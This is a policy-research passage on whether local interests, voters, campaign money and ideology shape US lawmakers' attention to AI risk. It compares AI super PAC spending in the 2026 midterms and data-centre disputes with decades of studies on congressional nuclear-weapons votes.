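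The study tests whether a local shock changes legislators' positions, not their attention. A legislator could introduce five gun bills after a shooting and still vote as before. Five California legislators told the researchers that they had wanted to act after attacks in their districts but faced pressure from their parties. One Republican said party leaders had warned that every tweet about gun control would add $1 million to the cost of defending the seat. The researchers could not confirm this, but they found that the legislator posted nothing about gun policy proposals for 181 days. If the story is true, the party discouraged legislators from drawing attention to gun policy as well as from voting for gun control.

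The researchers' data include more than 15,000 gun bills, so someone could count how many the 90 legislators sponsored before and after the shootings. An equivalent study of AI would be harder, because AI incidents are rarely confined to one district. But the parties have fought over guns for decades and over AI for only a few years, so a serious AI incident could probably change more votes.

### Worried voters

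Americans tell pollsters they are worried about AI. In a September 2026 Quinnipiac poll, 73% of respondents were at least somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. An AP-NORC poll published the following month found that 64% of adults, including majorities of both parties, thought AI was developing too fast.

Few politicians have won or lost because of such worries. Axios judged in *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (July 2026) that AI alone was not clearly deciding races. The reason is that a voter can fear AI and still choose a candidate because of prices, immigration or party. That probably remained true in November, even after the alarm of September. In the illustrative rule, V (votes) depends on how many people would change their vote over an issue, not on how many are worried about it.

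Even groups that exist to influence AI policy have campaigned on other subjects. Before the March primary in Texas, one of them spent about $372,000 on an advertisement for Chris Gober, a Republican candidate for Congress. The Texas Tribune (2026) reported that the advertisement called him a "MAGA warrior" and never explicitly mentioned AI. Its closest reference to AI was his support for investment in technology to "defeat China".

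Voters can also contact lawmakers directly. In ControlAI's British campaign, about 78 of the 125 lawmakers' signatures probably followed meetings, while only a few came from constituents' emails. Emails may matter more than this count suggests, because an email may persuade an MP to accept a meeting, and the signature is then attributed to the meeting.

### Data centres

Voters have put much more pressure on politicians over data centres. On 3 November 2026, they sided against data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). In South Carolina's Senate race, Democrat Annie Andrews beat Republican Darline Graham, whom she called "Data Center Darline". *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) credits opposition to data centres with helping to shape several key races.

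Unlike a catastrophic risk, a data centre is visible to residents, its harms fall on one district, and a politician who stops it can show voters the result. But residents usually complain about electricity bills, water and noise. Lawmakers can address all of these through laws on power prices or land use, without requiring anyone to test an AI model.

These disputes over data centres could still lead some lawmakers to take an interest in AI risk. An aide who spends months on a data centre may learn enough about AI to make the next AI bill easier to work on, and voting to regulate AI companies is politically safer in a district that distrusts them. The House Energy and Commerce Committee also handles electricity and AI. A lawmaker who fears advanced AI might support a halt to data centre construction because it would slow AI development.

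Micah Lasher, a Democratic state legislator from Manhattan, wants a moratorium on building data centres and cosponsored New York's AI safety law, the RAISE Act, according to Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026). But the state Senate passed the act in June 2025, well before data centres became a major issue in the midterms, so data centres probably didn't draw him to AI safety.

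None of the six main AI risk proposals in Congress in 2026 was mainly about data centres. To test whether local data-centre disputes draw members' attention to AI risk, a researcher could compare members whose districts had a dispute with members from similar districts that did not, counting bills on electricity separately from bills on advanced AI. If only the number of electricity bills rose, the disputes would not have increased attention to AI risk.

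### Two networks of AI money

Much of the AI industry's campaign money goes through super PACs, political committees that can spend unlimited sums on elections. The largest network, Leading the Future, launched in August 2025 and supports light regulation and a single national standard that would override state AI laws. The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, together gave another $25 million (Sataua, *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared*, 2026). By April 2026, the network said it had raised more than $140 million (Axios, *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up*, 2026).

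Its main rival, Public First, wants stronger safeguards. Anthropic gave $20 million to a related non-profit, though Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, notes that the company barred the money from being spent on elections. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, personally gave Public First $1 million. Each network has one arm for Democrats and another for Republicans. According to an article republished by Rep. Lieu's office, the labels "pro-industry" and "pro-safety" exaggerate the networks' differences, because both accept some safeguards.

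AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats in the 2026 elections. About a third went to one Democratic primary in Manhattan, where Alex Bores, a former computer engineer and co-author of the RAISE Act, was running against Lasher. The table shows that race and six others, with figures from Sataua, White (2026), *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*, and AInauten's *The $27 million AI proxy war over Alex Bores*.

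| Race | AI money | Result |
|---|---|---|
| New York 12th, Democratic primary | Pro-safety: $19.3m for Bores; pro-industry: $8.2m against | Bores lost to Lasher, 35% to 39.1% |
| South Carolina, Senate | Pro-industry: $4.8m for Graham (R) | Graham lost |
| Montana 1st | Pro-industry: $0.6m for Flint (R) | Flint lost |
| Florida 25th | Pro-industry: $0.3m for Moskowitz (D); pro-safety: $0.9m for Singer (R) | Moskowitz won |
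| Colorado 8th | Pro-safety: $1.6m for Rutinel (D) or against Evans (R) | Rutinel won |
| Alabama 2nd | Pro-safety: $1m for Marques (R), in the primary | Marques lost the general election |
| Nebraska, Senate | Pro-safety: $0.3m for Ricketts (R) | Ricketts won |

### Did the money change results?

Party explains the general-election results in the table better than AI money does. Democrats won all five contests between a Democrat and a Republican, whichever network had helped them. Ricketts, the only Republican winner, ran against an independent. Democrats took control of Congress that night, so many of these candidates would probably have won or lost without the AI money too.

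White calculates that, in the competitive races decided by the next morning, AI and cryptocurrency groups spent $74.7 million on the losing side and $28.3 million on the winning side. About $64 million of the losing total was cryptocurrency money in one Ohio race, so these totals are weak evidence about AI money. Still, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

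The attacks on Bores may have helped him at first. He was polling in single digits before Leading the Future got involved, according to Axios. The network began running advertisements against him in December 2025. He bought none of his own until 11 May, by which time The Verge (2026) considered him a front-runner.

But by March, a pro-safety group had also spent about $600,000 supporting him, so the attacks were not the only thing that had changed. Transformer's *Both sides claim the lead in AI’s high-stakes midterm race* reported that each side had a poll suggesting its own spending was working, and concluded that the real effect was very unclear.

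Bores's defeat doesn't show that the attacks worked either. His supporters spent more than twice as much as Leading the Future. Lasher also had other advantages, including ties to the city's political establishment and help from Michael Bloomberg's super PAC (The Verge Today, 2026). One race cannot show whether Bores would have done better if neither network had spent anything. Without that spending, he might have avoided the attacks but remained unknown.

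Both leading candidates in the primary had supported the RAISE Act, so voters were not choosing between a supporter and an opponent of AI safety laws. *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that Lasher also campaigned on the issue and rebuffed both companies after his victory. The district is heavily Democratic, so the primary in effect chose its next representative.

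The result could still affect how much attention Congress pays to AI risk. Bores helped write the act, while Lasher cosponsored it, which normally takes far less work. If Lasher supports AI safety bills but spends most of his time on housing, Congress will have another vote for those bills but will lack the advocate Bores might have been.

Other state legislators known for AI laws did win. Wiener, who led the passage of California's SB 53 in 2025, won the election to succeed Pelosi (The Information, *California Sends AI Safety Lawmaker to Congress*). He beat Connie Chan, whom Pelosi had endorsed (CBS News, *San Francisco voters elect state Sen. Scott Wiener to succeed Nancy Pelosi*, 2026). Manny Rutinel, who won in Colorado, had sponsored a 2024 state law on discrimination by AI systems. Voters can therefore change Congress's priorities by electing people with different interests, even if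 they chose them for other reasons.

### Did the money change what sitting lawmakers work on?

A group can lose an election and still influence lawmakers who were not running in it. White told NPR that one junior member would have little effect on AI regulation, and that a major aim of the spending was to send other candidates a message (Michigan Public, *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress*, 2026). Bores warned during the campaign that the attacks would deter other lawmakers from regulating AI (Brown, Izaguirre and Riccardi, *A New York House primary has become an AI industry family feud*, 2026). By October he thought the spending had "really served to elevate the issue of AI" (Bot Mutiny, *Leading the Future AI Super PAC*, 2026). Deterrence would reduce attention to AI risk and elevating the issue would increase it, but both effects could be real for different lawmakers.

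Congress as a whole showed no obvious sign of being scared away from AI risk after Bores lost on 23 June. Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act in July, and many more members took up AI risk in September. But that summer's AI incidents pushed members toward the issue, so the money may have discouraged some of them without stopping the overall rise. Lawmakers who quietly drop a bill because of a threat also leave no public record of doing so.

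Leading the Future spent about $10 million in the general election, mostly on safe seats, according to Stan. This suggests that it wanted more than victories. Money for a candidate who is certain to win cannot change the result, but it may earn goodwill or reward an ally. White describes cryptocurrency groups using the same strategy, which also improves their record of backing winners. Any effect of this money would appear in the bills that members write or block in 2027.

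Even then, a member who received money and later wrote a bill to override state AI laws might have wanted to write it anyway. The study by Enns and colleagues followed the same members over time and found some evidence that money can affect attention, but it concerned economic policy. By late 2026, neither AI network had existed long enough for a similar test.

Such a test could begin with members' records before August 2025, when Leading the Future launched. A researcher could match returning members in safe seats who received its help with members of the same party who had similar records but received none. If the members it helped later worked less on AI risk or more on overriding state laws, the money would be a plausible reason. To test whether threats deter lawmakers, the researcher would need to look separately at members who expect a difficult primary in 2028. Leading the Future still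 has just over $20 million, more than twice what it spent against Bores.

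## What decided votes on nuclear weapons?

Missile bases and weapons plants employ people in particular places, so votes on nuclear weapons are a good test of whether local jobs influence lawmakers more than ideology, meaning how liberal or conservative they are. Political scientists have run versions of this test since the 1970s, and most found that ideology predicted votes much better than local jobs did. However, researchers usually infer ideology from votes, the same thing they are trying to explain, which weakens the result.

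### Anti-ballistic missiles, bombers and the freeze

Between 1968 and 1970 the Senate argued over anti-ballistic missiles (ABMs), interceptors that would shoot down incoming nuclear missiles. Doty (1972), in *Can Investigations Improve Scientific Advice*, says no other weapons issue had caused such intense public debate. In August 1969 the Senate split 50–50 on whether to stop the Safeguard ABM system, and the system survived because the vice-president voted against stopping it.

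*The ABM Issue in the Senate, 1968–1970* (Bernstein and Anthony, 1974) used 14 recorded votes to rank senators by their support for anti-ballistic missiles (ABMs). On 12 August 1970, 33 senators voted to end work on the two existing Safeguard ABM sites (Voteview, *91st Congress > Senate > Vote 482*), and 47 voted against paying for more sites (Voteview, *Key Vote 91st Congress > Senate > Vote 483*). If senators were consistent, those who voted to end work on the existing sites would also have voted against paying for more. The 1970 votes fitted this pattern perfectly.

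Senators' positions followed their ideology rather than their party or the money their state stood to gain. The link with ideology grew stronger each year, and almost every senator who changed position between 1968 and 1970 moved into line with their ideology. Liberals and conservatives may therefore take a year or two to divide along the usual lines over a new weapon.

One senator's case shows how little local pressure could achieve. Time magazine reported during the 1969 debate that Thomas McIntyre, a New Hampshire Democrat, would suffer badly if the Pentagon closed the Portsmouth naval base, an important local employer. McIntyre still proposed withholding the money for operational missiles, and lost by 27 votes to 70 (Voteview's *91st Congress > Senate > Vote 56*). His amendment was milder than the strongest opponents wanted because it would have let research continue, and the base may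 have been part of the reason.

Later studies of other weapons reached similar conclusions. Fleisher's 1985 study of Senate votes on the B-1 bomber found that ideology mattered more than the economic benefit to a senator's state. The B-1 is not an ideal test, though, because its makers had spread the work over nearly every state, so almost all senators had something to gain. Lindsay's 1990 study of votes on strategic weapons (long-range nuclear missiles, bombers and submarines) also found that policy views outweighed local benefits.

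McCormick in 1985 and Overby in 1991 studied votes on the nuclear freeze and again found that the division between liberals and conservatives mattered most. But the freeze is a weak test of whether local jobs influence legislators' votes. The resolution, which the House passed by 278 votes to 149 in May 1983, was non-binding and largely symbolic, according to NZPA-Reuter's *Symbolic freeze vote tied to arms cuts*, so a member with a missile factory in their district could vote for it without eliminating any jobs.

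The freeze is a better test of whether voters' opinions mattered, because ten states held ballots on it in 1982 and nine approved it. That August, the House had rejected a freeze resolution by 204 votes to 202. Nine months later, a second resolution received 76 more votes, and the 26 seats Democrats had gained in between were too few to account for the increase. Some members may have responded to the ballots. Others may have found the second resolution easier to accept, because a late amendment would have ended the freeze if arms reductions didn't follow within a set time. The Senate set the freeze aside in October 1983 by 58 votes to 40, according to Voteview's *Key Vote 98th Congress > Senate > Vote 317*.

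### Can ideology predict itself?

Americans for Democratic Action (ADA), a liberal pressure group, picks 20 votes a year and rates each member by how often they took the liberal side. NOMINATE, the other common measure, uses nearly every recorded vote to place members on a scale from liberal to conservative. Both measures are based on votes rather than surveys of members' beliefs.

Suppose five of the ADA's 20 votes concern defence. Two senators agree on the other fifteen, but one supports every weapon and the other opposes them all, perhaps because one of them has a missile factory in their state. Their ratings will differ by 25 points out of 100, even though they disagree only about weapons. A researcher who uses the ratings to predict a sixth defence vote will predict it correctly, and may wrongly conclude that general ideology explains the vote.

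The simplest remedy is to remove the defence votes and recalculate the ratings. The two invented senators would then have the same rating, so it would no longer predict anything. If ratings based only on votes about taxes, schools and welfare still predict votes on missiles, local defence contracts are unlikely to explain the link. Researchers can also use ratings from before the weapon became an issue. The problem affects NOMINATE less because it uses hundreds of votes, so a few on defence barely change a member's score.

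These remedies leave a second problem. A conservative state tends to elect a conservative senator, who then votes for missiles. The senator's ideology predicts the vote, but the state's voters may be the underlying cause. Some economists tried to solve this by predicting each member's ideology from the district's income, industry and voting record, and treating the remainder as personal belief. Jackson and Kingdon objected in 1992 that the remainder also includes the effects of any district traits the researchers hadn't measured.

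An article from the Independent Institute, a libertarian think tank, proposes a test that needs no statistics. Both senators from a state represent the same people, so when they vote differently, at least one of them is not following the state's majority. A split vote rules out the state's economy as the whole explanation, but it doesn't show that the difference is personal. A Democratic and a Republican senator from the same state depend on different voters, and each may be voting as their own supporters want.

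Bartels (1991) avoided part of the problem by measuring public opinion directly. *Constituency Opinion and Congressional Policy Making* compared House votes on defence spending in 1981 with what people in the members' districts had told a survey the year before. Bartels estimated that public demand for a stronger military added almost $17 billion, or about 10%, to the next year's defence budget. Waggoner later found that voters' main worries did not reliably affect which bills members wrote. The findings may differ partly because defence spending was unusually prominent in 1980, and partly because Bartels studied votes rather than bills.

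The positions associated with each ideology have also changed. In 1960 John F. Kennedy, a Democrat, campaigned on the claim that the United States had too few missiles, but by 1970 liberals were leading the opposition to new ones. *Economic Interests and Congressional Voting on Security Issues* examines key Senate votes from 1947 to 2000 and argues that such changes make it hard to treat ideology as a fixed cause. It also argues that earlier studies defined local interest too narrowly, because a state that makes no weapons may still depend on exports and so have an economic stake in how the country uses its military power.

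Local interest probably matters more when the benefit is concentrated. *Hard Coals Make Bad Law*, a 1988 article about parochialism in the defence budget, cites a test by Nelson and Silberberg, who compared Senate votes on the whole defence budget with votes on particular weapons. Ideology mattered less in the votes on particular weapons, where senators had more to lose by ignoring their states' interests.

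Together, the studies support the claim that local weapons jobs seldom decide how a lawmaker votes. The evidence that lawmakers vote their personal convictions is much weaker, because none of the studies fully separates those convictions from the views of the voters and party members who put the lawmaker in office.

### Votes and cosponsorship

All of these studies are about positions. Jarvis (2001), in *The Phantom Menace*, comes closer to studying attention by comparing how members of Congress voted on missile defence in the 1990s with whether they cosponsored bills on it. Each member got two scores between 0 and 1, with higher scores meaning more support. Jarvis counted a district as having a local interest if it received more than $100 million for missile defence or lay within about ten miles of a contractor's plant.

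The table shows how much each factor raised or lowered the scores, with the others held constant. For ideology, it compares the most liberal possible member with the most conservative possible member, and for donations, it compares the member who received the most from the defence industry with one who received nothing.

| Factor | House votes | House cosponsorship | Senate votes | Senate cosponsorship |
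|---|---|---|---|---|
| Republican | +0.50 | No clear effect | +0.57 | +0.19 |
| Most liberal | −0.28 | No clear effect | −0.21 | −0.18 |
| Local contracts | No clear effect | No clear effect | No clear effect | No clear effect |
| Defence industry donations | No clear effect | +0.52 | No clear effect | No clear effect |
| Armed Services seat | +0.09 | No clear effect | No clear effect | +0.08 |
| Variation explained | 64% | 4% | 76% | 46% |

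Party almost completely determined the votes. House Republicans scored close to the maximum whatever their district, so there was hardly any variation for local contracts to explain. Party and ideology were also so closely related by then that Jarvis could not cleanly separate them. Bernstein and Anthony's finding that ideology mattered more than party may no longer apply, because it comes from a time when Republicans such as John Sherman Cooper of Kentucky and Margaret Chase Smith of Maine led the opposition to ABMs.

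By contrast, donations, rather than party or ideology, were the only factor with a clear effect on cosponsorship in the House. Jarvis suggests that members do such work for donors because it earns them little credit from voters. But the defence industry also gives to members who already help it, and Jarvis averaged donations over the decade, so it's unclear whether the donations or the cosponsorship came first. All five factors together explain only 4% of the variation in House cosponsorship, so the study mostly didn't measure what led some representatives and not others to work on missile defence.

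The evidence that local contracts had little effect is stronger for the House than for the Senate. In the House votes, the true effect is probably between −0.08 and +0.12, much smaller than the effect of party. Bernstein and Anthony had expected economic interests to matter more in the House than in the Senate, but on missile defence they apparently did not. In the Senate, only 30 of the 150 senators had a local interest, so Jarvis could have missed a modest effect.

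Funding for the programme also varied with party control. In all six budget years when Democrats controlled Congress, it authorised less than 90% of what the president had requested, even when the president was Bill Clinton, a fellow Democrat. After Republicans took over, it authorised more than 110% in four years out of five. The exception was 1998, when Congress cut about $294 million from one of the missile defence systems, apparently because it had failed well-publicised flight tests.

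*In Defense of Homeland, Pork, or Ideology* (Byers, 2006), an undergraduate thesis, found some link between a seat on the Senate Armed Services Committee and support for missile defence in one of three votes in June 2004. The other two votes were mostly partisan.

### Missile states and the Sentinel

The United States keeps about 400 land-based nuclear missiles in silos around three bases in Montana, North Dakota and Wyoming, with some of the silos across the border in Nebraska and Colorado. The Air Force plans to replace the missiles, which date from the 1970s, with a new model called Sentinel. The work involves more than 600 facilities in the five states, according to *Sentinel ICBM program hit by software delays, Minuteman extension risks* (Scanlon, 2026).

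Congress has had good reasons to reconsider the Sentinel programme. In July 2024 the Pentagon put its cost at $140.9 billion, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Sentinel ICBM to Have First Launch in 2027*. That was 81% more than the 2020 estimate and excluded $15.9 billion for the warhead, according to Arms Control Today's *Overbudget ICBM Program Survives Review*. The law requires a review after an overrun of this size. The Pentagon decided the programme was essential but withdrew its approval for full development, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026).

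Aviation Week's *USAF Sentinel Design Matures And Tests Continue Ahead Of Key Decision* reported that new cost figures were still not ready in September 2026. On 5 December, Wolfe (2026) reported in *As Clock Ticks Down on 2026, Sentinel EMD Re-Certification Near, Official Says* that a new approval was close.

John Garamendi, a California Democrat with no missile silos in his district, has led attempts to stop or delay Sentinel. In 2022 the House voted 309 to 118 against his proposal to pause it (Defense Daily's *House Votes Down NDAA Amendment To Stop Development Of Future Sentinel ICBM*). Democrats had a majority, so about a hundred of them must have declined to support the pause, and only a few of those can have had missile bases in their districts.

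In 2025, after the overrun, Garamendi tried to postpone $1.5 billion for the Sentinel programme, but the House Armed Services Committee rejected his amendment by 30 votes to 25, according to Defense Daily's *Garamendi Amendment To Delay Sentinel Fails*. The margin was close to the committee's party balance. The higher cost may have changed some Democrats' minds, but the money was part of a Republican budget bill that most Democrats opposed anyway.

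These votes suggest that Sentinel survives because of broad support for nuclear deterrence, and that members from the missile states could not save it alone. The five states have ten senators and 15 of the 435 representatives. Eight of those representatives are from Colorado, where the missiles are a small part of the economy.

Local interest is easier to see in legislators' work between votes than in the votes themselves. For years, senators of both parties from the states that host land-based missiles have worked in an informal coalition to defend them, and Congress has repeatedly passed provisions against reducing their number below 400. Deb Fischer, a Republican from Nebraska, one of the missile states, chairs the Senate subcommittee on nuclear forces. A senator from Florida, which has no missile silos, might vote the same way as Fischer every time without ever seeking a briefing on the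 missiles.

The House shows the same pattern on a small scale. In June 2026 the Armed Services Committee considered about 900 proposed amendments to the annual defence bill. One amendment it adopted, from Ronny Jackson of Texas, called for a briefing (Salem (2026), in *House NDAA passes nuclear amendments, rejects Garamendi’s and others*). Jackson's district borders Pantex, the plant that assembles and dismantles American nuclear warheads. The committee passed the amendment in a batch by voice vote, so a study of recorded votes would miss it. The House passed the whole bill in July by 216 votes to 212, largely on party lines (Williams (2026), in *House narrowly passes $1.15 trillion defense bill*), so that vote is not evidence of any member's interest in warheads.

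Legislators also work persistently on nuclear weapons for reasons other than local jobs. Angus King of Maine, an independent whose state has no missiles, asked at an April 2026 Senate hearing about getting Sentinel back on schedule (Exchange Monitor's *Morning Briefing* (2026)). He is the senior member of the minority side on Fischer's subcommittee, which is a likelier explanation than local jobs. Three of the full Armed Services Committee's 27 members in early 2025 came from missile states, about as many as chance would produce. Garamendi and Ed Markey have opposed nuclear weapons for years with no local jobs to gain.

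Local interests can also lead legislators to oppose a weapon's deployment. In the late 1970s the Air Force wanted to move its new MX missiles among thousands of shelters in Nevada and Utah, which would have taken up huge areas of land. Senators Paul Laxalt and Jake Garn, both conservative Republicans who favoured a strong nuclear force, fought the plan because of its location, though they did not oppose the missile itself. President Reagan dropped the plan in 1981. Sentinel could cause a smaller dispute of this kind, since the Air Force may buy land for 120 new silos, as Hadley (2026) reports in *Air Force May Buy Land for 120 New Sentinel ICBM Silos*.

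Lindsay's *Congress and Nuclear Weapons* traces the growth of congressional interest since the 1960s through both committee work and floor votes, with the MX as one of four detailed cases. This approach suits the study of attention better than the roll-call studies do, but four weapons are too few to measure how much each cause contributed.

### Experts and the New START treaty

During the ABM debate, senators could find distinguished scientists on both sides. Edmund Muskie of Maine told the Senate in 1969 that able Americans disagreed on "every critical issue" in the debate, according to the Congressional Record. Senators who respected experts still had to choose which ones to believe, and ideology gave them an easy way to do so.

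Most military experts supported New START in 2010, including the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the general in charge of nuclear forces. The secretary of defence supported it too. The treaty limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each and let them inspect each other's forces. Richard Lugar, the senior Republican on the Foreign Relations Committee, had worked on Russian weapons for almost two decades. He supported the treaty early and drafted the resolution of approval that the committee adopted by 14 votes to 4.

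The Senate approved the treaty on 22 December by 71 votes to 26, six more than the two-thirds it needed. Every Democrat and 13 Republicans voted for it, while 26 Republicans voted against it.

All the senators had access to the same military testimony, so it can't explain why one Republican voted yes and another no. It may have protected all thirteen from the charge of weakness, and without it the treaty could well have failed. But Republicans on the Armed Services Committee, who had closer contact with the military, were less likely to support the treaty. Only two of the twelve, Scott Brown and Susan Collins, voted yes, compared with 11 of the other 27 Republicans who voted. Senators who distrust arms control may be more likely to seek a seat on that committee, so this doesn't show that the testimony turned anyone against the treaty.

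Earlier treaties passed the Senate far more easily than New START. Senators approved the first START treaty by 93 to 6 in 1992 and another treaty reducing warheads by 95 to 0 in 2003. Republican presidents had signed both, and Democrats supported them. By the time Barack Obama, a Democrat, signed New START, party conflict was much stronger, while experts' advice had changed less.

Lugar's influence is hard to isolate. Two other Republicans on his committee, Bob Corker and Johnny Isakson, also voted for the treaty, and Lugar's reputation may have made that easier. But the Obama administration had promised about $85 billion over ten years to modernise the nuclear weapons complex. Corker and Lamar Alexander represented Tennessee, where a plant at Oak Ridge processes uranium for weapons and was due to get a large new building, so both had a local reason to support the treaty in return for the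 funding. Jon Kyl of Arizona, who had pressed hardest for the money, still voted against the treaty.

The missile states provide a rough test of local interest. The treaty might have led to the closure of some silos, yet eight of the ten senators from the five states voted for it. All seven Democrats and Mike Johanns, a Nebraska Republican, voted yes, while the two Republicans from Wyoming voted no. Party alone would have predicted nine of the ten votes correctly. However, missile-state senators sought assurances before the vote that the administration would keep the land-based force, so local interest may have affected the terms without deciding the votes.

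New START expired on 5 February 2026, which left the two largest nuclear powers without a binding limit on their strategic weapons for the first time in decades. The treaty allowed only one extension, which the two governments had used in 2021. Russia had offered to keep to the limits for another year, but President Trump called for a new and better treaty instead.

Markey and other Democrats who work on arms control wanted to keep the limits. Fischer and Roger Wicker, the Republican chair of the Armed Services Committee, had long argued that the United States needed a larger force to deter both Russia and China. Most of these members had already been working on the subject. Of the 13 Republicans who had voted for the treaty, only Collins and Lisa Murkowski were still in the Senate.

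The expiry did not require a vote in Congress, so a database of recorded votes has no record of one of the largest changes in nuclear policy in fifty years.

### What carries over to AI risk and biosecurity

AI risk and biosecurity have no comparable series of votes. The main AI risk bills of 2026 never reached the floor, and the Senate's 99 to 1 vote on state AI laws doesn't help compare senators because nearly all of them voted the same way. Biosecurity measures usually pass as part of a larger health or defence bill.

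The ABM result may be the most useful for predicting votes on AI. Senators' early positions often didn't match their ideology, but three years of repeated votes aligned the two. The politics of AI risk resembles the first of those years, with Bernie Sanders and Josh Hawley both attacking AI companies. If the parallel holds, several prominent votes on AI in 2027 and 2028 would divide members into liberals and conservatives, and a senator's early independence would not reliably predict later votes. State legislators' votes on AI had already become more partisan by 2022. But liberals and conservatives had argued about the Soviet Union for twenty years before the ABM votes, and neither side has an equally settled view of AI.

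Local interests would work differently for AI. AI companies' best-paid jobs are concentrated in a few districts, while data centres are spreading to many. In June 2026, the House committee rejected data centre amendments to the defence bill (Picon and Davidson (2026), in *House panel rejects data center, offshore drilling amendments to NDAA*). As with the MX, a member may support the technology but oppose a data centre in their own district. Missile jobs depend on a budget that Congress must pass every year, so local members have a regular reason to defend them. An AI company needs no new law to continue, so its local member can often protect it by doing nothing.

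In biosecurity, local jobs can give legislators a reason to support preparedness funding even if they never think about pandemics, because the money goes to vaccine makers and university laboratories in the areas they represent. Rules on risky experiments or synthetic DNA sales would impose costs on some of the same employers, so a researcher should test funding bills and regulatory bills separately.

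Researchers can avoid the worst of the measurement problem by using ideology scores from 2023 and 2024. These scores predate nearly all important votes on AI risk in Congress, so those later votes cannot have influenced them. If the study also counted hearings and bills, it could show whether the members who vote for AI safety are also the ones who work on it.
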